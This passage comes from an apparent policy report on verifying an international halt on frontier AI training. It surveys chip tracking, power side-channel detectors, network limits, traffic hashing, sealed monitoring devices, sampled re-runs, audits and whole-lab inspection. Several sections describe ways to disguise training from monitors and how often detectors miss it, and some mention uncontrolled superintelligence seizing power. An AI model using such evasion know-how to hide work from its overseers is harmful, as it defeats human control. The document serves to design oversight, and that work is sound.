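Scher and colleagues propose adding location tracking to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls them. From the first day of the treaty, any chip that received a security or performance update would also have to report its location. But owners could refuse the updates, and the security features on today's chips would probably not stop a determined government. Scher and colleagues therefore expect the method to work mainly against smugglers and other private owners, and would not rely on it alone.

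When this plan came out in November 2025, American law did not require AI chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that May, proposed requiring it for advanced chips sold abroad. Such a rule could have shown much sooner that Megaspeed's chips were missing. But an export rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, or chips that smugglers have already taken to China. A treaty would need a broader rule, and China would have to accept it for its own chips too.

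### Surveillance and authoritarian power

Critics worry that governments could turn these powers against their own people. A register of large clusters would be one of the milder measures, since few private individuals own that many chips. Scher and colleagues also propose undercover police operations, monitoring of chip repair businesses, and campaigns that describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic duty. These would affect many more people, and a government could abuse them by accusing its critics of hiding chips.

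Tracking researchers would be more intrusive. Barnett suggests that officials could enforce limits on AI research by regularly interviewing researchers about their work. He adds that this would fail if researchers moved to uncooperative countries, and governments might respond by restricting their travel. Nobody knows how many people would need watching. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI algorithms substantially, but it also says the number could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

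A treaty could also give an authoritarian government a respectable excuse for surveillance it already wanted. Other countries might help, since members would share information about chip sales, electricity use and suspected violations.

Scher and colleagues accept these dangers because they consider the present course worse. Advanced AI could help a ruler run mass surveillance, propaganda and a police state. A superintelligence that nobody controlled could permanently take power away from everyone. If those are the likely alternatives, even fairly intrusive inspections seem less dangerous.

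The reply is weaker against people who think the risk is small or that lighter regulation would be enough to control it. It also does not show that every measure on the list is necessary. For example, a country could register large clusters without interviewing researchers and still learn where most of its chips were. Barnett answers that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research because of algorithmic progress.

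*If Anyone Builds It* uses the same trend to argue that waiting would lead to controls that restrict people's freedom more. Today, governments could concentrate on data centres with thousands of chips. If algorithms improved until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor people's home computers or stop trying to control AI through its chips.

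## Checking what the chips are used for

Training and inference run on the same chips, so inspectors who have counted the machines in a data centre still don't know what those machines are doing. One company might be answering customers' questions while another trains a new model in an identical building. Under a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors would also have to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one that is only slightly larger.

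Inspectors could check what the chips are used for by reading the operator's code and data, but few operators would let them. The weights and code are trade secrets, the logs contain customers' private conversations, and an army or intelligence service may be using some of the chips. A state may therefore have to weaken its own security to prove that it is complying with an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

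According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that an operator really did the work it declared and that this work obeyed the rules. They also have to confirm that no chips are missing from the register and that the chips did nothing else, since a truthful log of 95% of a data centre's work is of little use if the other 5% was a forbidden training run.

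The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days perform about 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold. The methods could therefore work as intended and still miss some training runs that MIRI would ban. They are better suited to a halt with a higher threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues give as an example.

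Most of these methods were only designs in 2025, but researchers have since begun to test them. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) reported that a small group of engineers was working on the technology. Published tests from 2026 give error rates for some methods, mostly those that measure electricity.

### Measuring electricity

Training and inference use power in different patterns, and an inspector's own sensor can detect the difference from outside the machine. During a large training run, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that takes about a second. Power use during inference is less regular because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

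In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on these recordings could distinguish AI training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not included in its training data. Weight updates were the most recognisable part of AI training because they cause a brief dip in power and never happen during inference.

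Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a cheat using the slowest disguise would need more than three times as long to train on the same chips.

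A detector of this kind may fail against a disguise its designers didn't think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by training a monitor only on permitted work, so that it flags everything else. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this approach in 2024, though they thought classifying work by power consumption would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to cheat.

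In Kimpson's 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If a data centre had 10,000 chips, each with a monitor that raised a false alarm about once every nine hours, inspectors would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because the error rate is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when the monitors on hundreds of chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run, but they would then be more likely to miss a small one.

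The monitor also depends on the quality of the recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record some legitimate activity, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly and they soon notice the mistake. If someone has corrupted the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can test it with work they know to be training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure. His test model had 168 million weights, over a thousand times fewer than a large frontier model, and ran on a single chip.

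A meter on the power supply to a whole building would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, estimate that it would need to take only two readings a second. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they tested their method on simulated data. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A site checked every five minutes would therefore produce about three false alarms a day.

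Judging a whole day's data together works better. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective of eight disguises. At that rate, the 86 large sites that Epoch AI had covered by September would produce about 31 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute.

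These figures need confirmation at a real site. The method detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle could trigger a false detection. It also assumes that the chips train in step, as they do in most large runs today.

Electricity readings reveal less than code does, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even to reconstruct users' text. A rival government could therefore use a fast probe to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so inspectors could use a slower probe, which would probably leak less.

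### Limiting and recording network traffic

Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can still be used for inference but not for large-scale training. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

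A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token, with its formatting, takes up 200 bytes:

128 × 2,000 × 200 bytes ≈ 51 megabytes a second

Now suppose that several groups try to train a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes per weight. In ordinary training, each group would have to send about one terabyte in every round:

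1 terabyte ÷ 51 megabytes a second ≈ 19,500 seconds, or 5.4 hours

If the connections between groups of chips were limited, a training round that normally takes about a second would take more than five hours. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think operators could set the limits with minor changes to existing equipment. But researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, and Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will soon be almost as efficient as training at one. Limiting connections also would not prevent training inside a single group, and 128 H100s could reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in about 90 days.

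Inspectors could also keep a record of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that copies this traffic and calculates a hash of each batch. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same data but cannot be used to reconstruct the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they can choose some of them and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, where a computer compares the data with the declared work. If the operator had altered the data, the hash would no longer match.

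Splitters in the optical cables send each side a copy of the light signal, so the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. The operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed the hashes on the way.

The device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of a building, but it doesn't stop the work. Some information could also leak out unnoticed in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The design also depends on guards to make sure the building has no other link to the outside.

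Nobody had built the device when its design was published in June. The designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other teams have already built similar traffic filters that run at full speed, so this gap is probably one of the smaller obstacles.

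### Using features built into the chips

AI chips already measure their own power use, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, collected once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Its program identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. The readings contain no code, weights or training data, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip.

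Over five rounds, the two researchers alternated between inventing disguises and improving the program. On the hardest disguised work, the program's accuracy ranged from 43 to 87% when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp got better results with an outside probe, but the two teams used different chips and disguises, so their figures are not directly comparable.

A more basic weakness of built-in readings is that they pass through software the operator controls. A cloud company can use them to check on its customers, because the customers control only their own programs. A foreign inspector checking on the cloud company would need chips that protect the readings from tampering. The method is therefore much closer to being ready for domestic regulation than for a treaty.

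Some chips also offer Confidential Computing, a mode that runs a program in a sealed-off part of the chip and can certify which program ran. Baker and colleagues think features like this could eventually give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work. But each government would have to trust that nobody had hidden a weakness in the hardware, which a software update cannot repair after the chip has left the factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary has not hidden such a weakness.

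Insecure chips might therefore need replacing, which could happen fairly quickly. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling about every nine months, and every new chip has the secure design, secure chips will provide half of that power after nine months and three-quarters after eighteen. But somebody must first develop a design that both governments accept. Barnett and colleagues suggest a halt that stops chip production, which would also stop the replacements.

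### Adding sealed monitoring devices

Governments could instead attach their own devices to existing chips. The best-known proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip and can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure protects both and might destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

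Scher and Thiergart describe a device that could show that a chip is doing its declared work. The device compares the contents of the chip's memory with what the declared job should have put there. It can report whether they match without showing the contents to the inspectors. This would prove much more than a power reading, because it could distinguish one training run from another.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. If one device could monitor a server with eight chips, covering a stock of 40 million chips would mean installing five million devices. Each device would have to be very reliable, because a false alarm could destroy several chips, and an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025.

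Harack and colleagues make a less ambitious proposal, in which simple devices in each data centre would collect evidence and a separate data centre that both sides had verified would analyse it. Inspectors would also need this separate data centre for the next method.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could log every job and give the inspectors a hash of each record to prevent later changes. The inspectors would then pick some records at random. The operator would send the code, weights and data for those jobs to a cluster that both sides had checked and were guarding together. The cluster would repeat each job and report only whether the result matched the log.

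Inspectors need surprisingly few samples. If a fraction f of the records are false, a single random check has a 1 − f chance of missing the fraud. The chance that n independent checks all miss it is (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of an operator's records are false, about 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The numbers are the same whether the operator has a million records or a billion.

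The formula also gives the number of checks a treaty would require. In 30 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 0.39% of that. If the operator had recorded the run as something else, inspectors who re-ran 775 equal-sized pieces of the month's work would have a 95% chance of finding at least one piece of it.

The equal sizes matter because an operator could otherwise hide the whole run in one of 10,000 records of very different sizes. If inspectors chose 300 records without regard to size, they would have only a 3% chance of picking that one. They should either divide the work into equal pieces or choose each job with a probability proportional to its size.

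The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict which records inspectors will choose, and that re-running a false record always exposes it. If re-runs expose only half of the false records, the chance of detection in the 300-sample example falls from 95% to 78%. Inspectors could compensate by checking about 600 records. Wrongly rejecting honest records is a worse problem. If re-runs do this 1% of the time, an honest operator also has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Inspectors would have to repeat the failed checks or accept a certain number of failures.

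Honest records could fail the check because AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice. The order in which a chip adds numbers slightly affects rounding, and that order can change with the other jobs the chip is handling. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many inference systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of jobs are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software intended to make a frontier model's results reproducible with little loss of speed. Operators would still have to record the hardware, software and grouping they used, and the trusted cluster would need the same hardware or an exact imitation of it.

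Above all, sampling covers only work that appears in the log. Inspectors therefore need compute accounting, in which they add up the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose that 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours, and that inspectors can account for 6.9 million:

300,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations a second ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

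The unexplained 4% would be enough for a run above the Strict Threshold. The chips might have been idle or waiting for data, so inspectors would want to estimate from their power draw how much they had computed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (November 2026) describes how tightly such measurements can bound the amount of hidden computation as an open question. The tests described earlier had a different task, which was to recognise training from its rhythm.

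The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say that building small clusters both sides can secure is an open challenge. The inspectors would learn little from a report that a result matched, but the cluster would hold copies of some of the world's most valuable models in one building, so a thief would need only one break-in to reach them.

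Cryptography could make some re-runs unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. The company running the model first commits to it, then supplies a mathematical proof with each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on pacing. The proofs would show that declared answers were genuine, but inspectors would still have to find out whether other chips in the building were doing something else.

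FlashProve and much of the other recent work deal with inference. Lui (2026) explains the appeal in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*: if a treaty bans all training, inspectors only have to confirm that every chip is running a permitted model. Checking that a training run stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The AI Futures Project wants to begin with inference checks and add training checks later. Lui agrees that inference checks are useful but warns against putting most of the money and political effort into them. MIRI's treaty would need both kinds of check from the start, because it permits supervised training below the Strict Threshold.

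### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Some rules depend on the purpose of the work. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap applies to capabilities research but not to safety research, and the two can produce the same power readings. Even a perfect re-run would confirm only that an experiment took place, so someone would still have to judge what it was for.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research and development, for safety research and for serving customers. Independent auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. The auditors would have to check that the compute they could see was divided as the company claimed, and that the company had no other compute. Lifland would like companies to publish the results too, but considers the audit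 more important.

He argues that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips needs audits like these, including plans that do not mention compute. To enforce the waiting period in Amodei's speed limit, for example, auditors would have to check that none of a company's internal research jobs ran the new model, and that research did not continue through the version sold to customers. A company could still break the rule on a computer the auditors didn't know about.

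Lifland also thinks audits would let governments slow research on better algorithms. If a government delays only the training runs, researchers keep improving their methods. Developers could then make a sudden leap when training resumed, or a rival could steal the improvements. A cap on research compute would reduce this build-up, though some researchers would still have good ideas without running many experiments.

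These disclosures need less new technology than any other method here. A company already decides which jobs get which chips, so auditors could start from its internal records. They would probably learn more secrets than inspectors using sensors, because they might have to read experiment plans to decide whether a project counted as safety research. A company might accept that from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. It would be much less willing to show the plans to a Chinese inspector, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American auditor. The disclosures are therefore a promising way to enforce an American slowdown, but they would be weak evidence that countries were complying with an international one.

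### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could not yet verify agreements to detect and respond to emergencies in computing either, and answered "maybe" on whether states could do so five years later. They based these forecasts on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms, and think checks on data centres might be possible within a few years.

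The 2026 tests make power measurement look more promising than it did when these reports came out, but they covered only single chips, small groups of chips or simulated buildings. The field has also grown. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on how to verify AI development. Baker and colleagues could think of a plausible answer to every problem they found, but they expected that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress. They considered whistleblower programmes and interviews much closer to ready.

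Combining methods would help, because an operator who fooled a power meter would still have to explain the missing chip-hours. It would help less if the methods shared a weakness, such as an incomplete list of chips. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that, for now, a treaty to pause training would probably require governments to shut data centres down, and that these methods would later allow the centres to reopen.

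| Method | What it could show | What it might reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on each chip | Whether the chip is training | Possibly details of the model or users' text | Tested on one H200 |
| Power meter for a whole site | Whether a large training run is under way | Probably little beyond the site's activity | Tested on simulated data |
| Limits on connections | That groups of chips cannot easily train together | Almost nothing about the work | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
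| Hashes of network traffic | That data leaving the site match the declared work | Only hashes, until the secure check | Designed; hardware not built by June |
| Built-in chip readings | Whether the chip is training | General activity, but no code or data | Tested on nine chip types; treaty use needs protection from tampering |
| Confidential Computing | Which program the chip ran | Little, if the chip is secure | Early versions exist; not secure enough against states |
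| Sealed devices such as FlexHEG | That the chip's memory matches the declared job | Little, if the device is secure | 2024 estimate of under two years to design and test one version |
| Re-running samples | That declared work is genuine | Little to inspectors, but the cluster holds secrets | Sampling method is simple; trusted cluster still a major obstacle |
| Proofs of inference | That a particular model produced an answer | Little beyond the proof itself | Research system announced in November |
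| Audited disclosures | How a company divides its compute | Plans and internal records, to auditors | Proposed; could begin with existing records |

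## Whether a halt must wait for better verification

Nobody has yet shown that these monitoring methods would work across a full data centre run by a government that wants to cheat. Many people who want to slow AI development conclude that a halt must wait until engineers build better tools. They reason that rivals will stop only if they can check on each other, and that today's tools don't let them do this well enough.

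### The argument for tools first

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made a version of this argument in *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic's research institute. They described how much of the work of building AI had already passed to AI. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Favaro and Clark thought the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, because people might lose control of AI if it became able to develop its own successors unaided.

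Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too, in a way that everyone could verify, but it did not offer to stop alone. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark consider this harder than limiting missiles because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead.

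Rivals sometimes make agreements that they cannot check. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how their agreement would work. But an unverified agreement may not restrain a country that wants to break it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. A short halt needs less assurance than a long one, and Anthropic itself later delayed its next training run without being able to check on Chinese companies.

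There is good evidence that the tools are immature. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It wants the government and industry to build test clusters and hold contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without being caught. Some of this work has started. The hardware firm Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for re-running work on one rack of H200s. A start-up called Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

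A halt has to wait for new verification tools only if there is no other way to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart think that more access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

### The Council on Foreign Relations reply

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed with Anthropic's warning but thought the company had understated the obstacles. He found four of them in Anthropic's own report: there is little time, past arms control is a poor model, verification must cover every serious developer, and a pause would need control over the chip supply. He added that China, which Anthropic's discussion never named, was unlikely to cooperate. He saw Beijing's interest in AI safeguards as largely an attempt to reduce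 the American lead.

Lack of time is also a problem for those who want to build verification tools first. Goldstein thought that AI able to improve itself might be two years away. Harack and colleagues allowed five years of serious effort to make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. If both estimates are right, a halt that waits for the tools will come about three years too late.

China's reluctance is a more serious objection, and better sensors would not remove it. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were suspicious of Anthropic. They noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public three days before it published its report, and that a pause would make it harder for new competitors to catch up. They also doubted that anyone could verify a pause. They expected AI to advance by several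 generations while diplomats negotiated, and noted that eight American technology firms had agreed in May to put their AI on classified military networks.

Goldstein suspects China of wanting to hold back the United States, and the Fudan researchers suspect an American company of wanting to hold back its rivals. Verification could show each side that the other had stopped, but not why the other wanted a halt. Some researchers in both countries are nevertheless working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each could check. It cautions that some methods are more mature than others and that both governments and industry would have to help find acceptable ones.

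### Inspectors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) argues that a slowdown need not wait for better verification. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read the companies' messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

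AI companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes. They save logs of experiments to track computing costs, and the article reports that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. If a treaty banned AI systems from conducting AI research by themselves, inspectors could list the jobs using the most compute, read the code for the largest ones and ask the engineers what those jobs were for. They could also test a model before and after post-training to see whether its general abilities had improved more than the treaty allowed. AI systems could search the logs for suspicious activity and refer it to a person.

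Inspectors with this much access could read the plans for an experiment and judge its purpose. They could therefore enforce rules that cannot be enforced with power meters, such as Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research.

Inspectors would still depend heavily on records the company controls. A company working with its government could alter the logs before inspectors saw them, or run a second set of projects under false names. Inspectors would need independent evidence, such as power readings, to tell whether the logs covered everything the chips had done. They could also miss researchers who discussed a new algorithm away from the office and wrote nothing down.

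Interviews might reveal such a project, but Baker and colleagues warn that this depends on how well the people involved can lie, and that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person in a secret project has an independent 1% chance of exposing it:

200 people: 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% chance of exposure

20 people: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% chance of exposure

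Hiding a large project would be risky on these invented figures, but a small team might well escape notice. In a country that severely punishes informers, the chance that any one person informs could be far below 1%.

A government could also do the forbidden work at a hidden site. AI Frontiers would rely on chip counts, satellite images and electricity data to find hidden projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can detect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it bases this estimate on a single study and lists deliberate concealment among the problems that need more research. A site of that size could exceed MIRI's training limit in little more than a day.

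Inspectors must also be willing to visit the countries they inspect. Pharmaceutical Technology reported a German trade association's claim that many German drug inspectors were refusing to visit China because its anti-espionage law might treat an ordinary audit as spying. China had not arrested any Western drug inspectors for doing audits. An AI inspector would collect much more sensitive information, so a treaty would have to guarantee inspectors immunity from arrest.

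### Whether the loss of secrets is tolerable

Whole-lab inspection would let people working for each country's main rival see inside its companies. AI Frontiers argues that this is tolerable because the companies' secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and share discoveries on internal message boards. Spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break into the networks. A country that tried to race ahead in secret would therefore probably lose its methods to its rival anyway.

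Some evidence supports this. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies were stealing American AI technology with state support. But he also put China about seven months behind the United States, so the leaks have not closed the gap. China has fewer chips, which probably explains part of the gap, but some of it may come from methods Chinese companies have not obtained. Inspection would also reveal more than theft, which yields only fragments, because inspectors would get an organised archive and could ask the engineers to explain it.

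Gan's model offers a rough idea of how much time a leader might lose if inspections exposed its secrets. In his illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods. If inspections doubled the rate at which the follower picked up those methods, it would catch up in about 9 months under his equations. The leader would then have about three months less to respond if the other country broke the agreement.

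Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain as it goes on. Countries keep adding chips, so a secret project could take less time to reach the level at which AI development was halted, and deterring one requires more monitoring. In his main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until about month 19. The table adds two calculations, made with his equations, that assume the follower learns the leader's methods twice as fast.

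| Assumption | Cooperation lasts until about | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | Month 19 | Gan |
| Leaks double | Month 11 | Calculated from Gan's equations |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 32 | Gan |
| Leaks double and monitoring costs half as much | Month 27 | Calculated from Gan's equations |

Inspectors could therefore be worth having even if they took many secrets home, provided they made monitoring much cheaper. The exact number of months depends on assumed payoffs and rates of progress, and Gan's monitoring cost does not include the harm to a country's security from being watched. The leader would also give up more than the follower, which could make the United States less willing than China to accept the exchange.

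AI Frontiers has a weaker case on secrets other than training methods. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. An inspector who saw a list of these vulnerabilities before the software's owners fixed them could pass it to military hackers. AI companies also handle customers' private data and, increasingly, classified work. Inspectors can read a work log without access to model weights, so a treaty could withhold weights, vulnerabilities and customer data from them. But each exclusion would give cheats a place to hide forbidden work.

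Delaying inspectors' access might help protect ordinary trade secrets, because a training method would be less valuable to a rival after six months. But a forbidden training run could finish long before then. Harack and colleagues list the delay between an activity and its inspection among the terms that governments would have to negotiate.

### Coarser limits

Governments could avoid much of this intrusion by limiting new data centre capacity, which is easier to observe. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Satellites can detect the largest sites and the heat they give off. The post compares the arrangement to nuclear safeguards, under which countries declare their facilities, inspectors account for the material in them, and cameras and seals show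 whether anyone has moved it.

Such a cap would be easy to check but would stop very little at first. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its cooling, a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 700,000 of them:

700,000 × 10^15 = 7 × 10^20 operations a second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (7 × 10^20) ≈ 710,000 seconds, or about 8 days

One existing site of that size could therefore match the compute used for Grok 4 in just over a week. The author argues that self-improving AI will need huge amounts of new capacity, but a company could also take chips from its customers and use them for research. Owners could also replace old chips with more efficient ones. The cap would matter more with time. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost seven times as large after two years, and a cap could prevent much of that growth. It might also make a pause last longer, because growth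 in computing power weakens the agreement in Gan's model.

Governments that can see little of what data centres are doing have to forbid more of it to stop current AI development. Suppose a data centre uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, 25% to train models for medicine and other permitted purposes, and 15% to train a more capable general model, which a treaty forbids. The table shows how much of the data centre's work inspectors would have to stop to be sure of stopping the forbidden 15%.

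| What inspectors can tell | What they would have to stop | Share of chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chips are running | Everything | 100% |
| Whether the chips are training or serving customers | All training | 40% |
| What each training run is for | The forbidden run | 15% |

The Institute for Progress also expects that a reliable agreement today would require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. It warns that without better verification tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. The institute sees this as a reason to invest in verification before anyone slows down. People who think the danger is close could accept the same trade-off and prefer the shutdown.

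### What nuclear inspectors counted

AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, shows why this worked and how little the inspectors needed to see. It limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and it counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted its warheads to confirm that it carried no more than the declared number. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, and inspectors did not count those in storage. Inspectors also watched the gates of certain missile factories around the clock, as AI inspectors might do at chip factories.

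The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks in 1982 and signed the treaty in 1991, and it took effect in December 1994. Its successor, New START, took only about a year to negotiate, in 2009 and 2010, because both sides had long experience of inspections. Anthropic is right that verification systems can take decades to build, counting the satellites and earlier treaties that made them possible, but inspections can start much sooner. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took six years to negotiate, and inspectors began work in July 1988, a month after it took effect.

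Computation is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, largely because it leaves little evidence. An inspector who arrives a month late can still find an extra warhead, but a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run within hours, and the resulting model would fit on a portable drive. New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting the 86 large data centres that Epoch AI had covered by September would take almost five years. Inspectors would therefore have to live near the sites or leave instruments there. If each site needed ten inspectors on duty day and night, and each post took five people to fill, 86 sites would require 4,300 inspectors.

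Inspectors also had only to count warheads, which have one purpose, whereas they would have to find out what each chip is being used for. The INF inspectors had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because some permitted missiles resembled banned ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, and argues that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. That is true, but to enforce a halt on training, inspectors would need only to detect training, and physical measurements such as power readings may be able to do that.

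Small violations also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with 6,000 each, but one hidden cluster could produce a model more capable than any the treaty allowed.

### What could be verified, and how soon

How long a halt must wait depends on how much activity governments want to allow during it. Within weeks of an agreement, inspectors could confirm that the largest known data centres had shut down, or count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removed them. Scher and Thiergart judge that such inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it needs many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The estimate of weeks is an inference from these judgements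 and from the INF inspections, which started quickly, but only after diplomats had spent years negotiating the rules. AI Frontiers argues that a country could introduce whole-lab inspection rapidly at home, but gives no timetable for admitting foreign inspectors.

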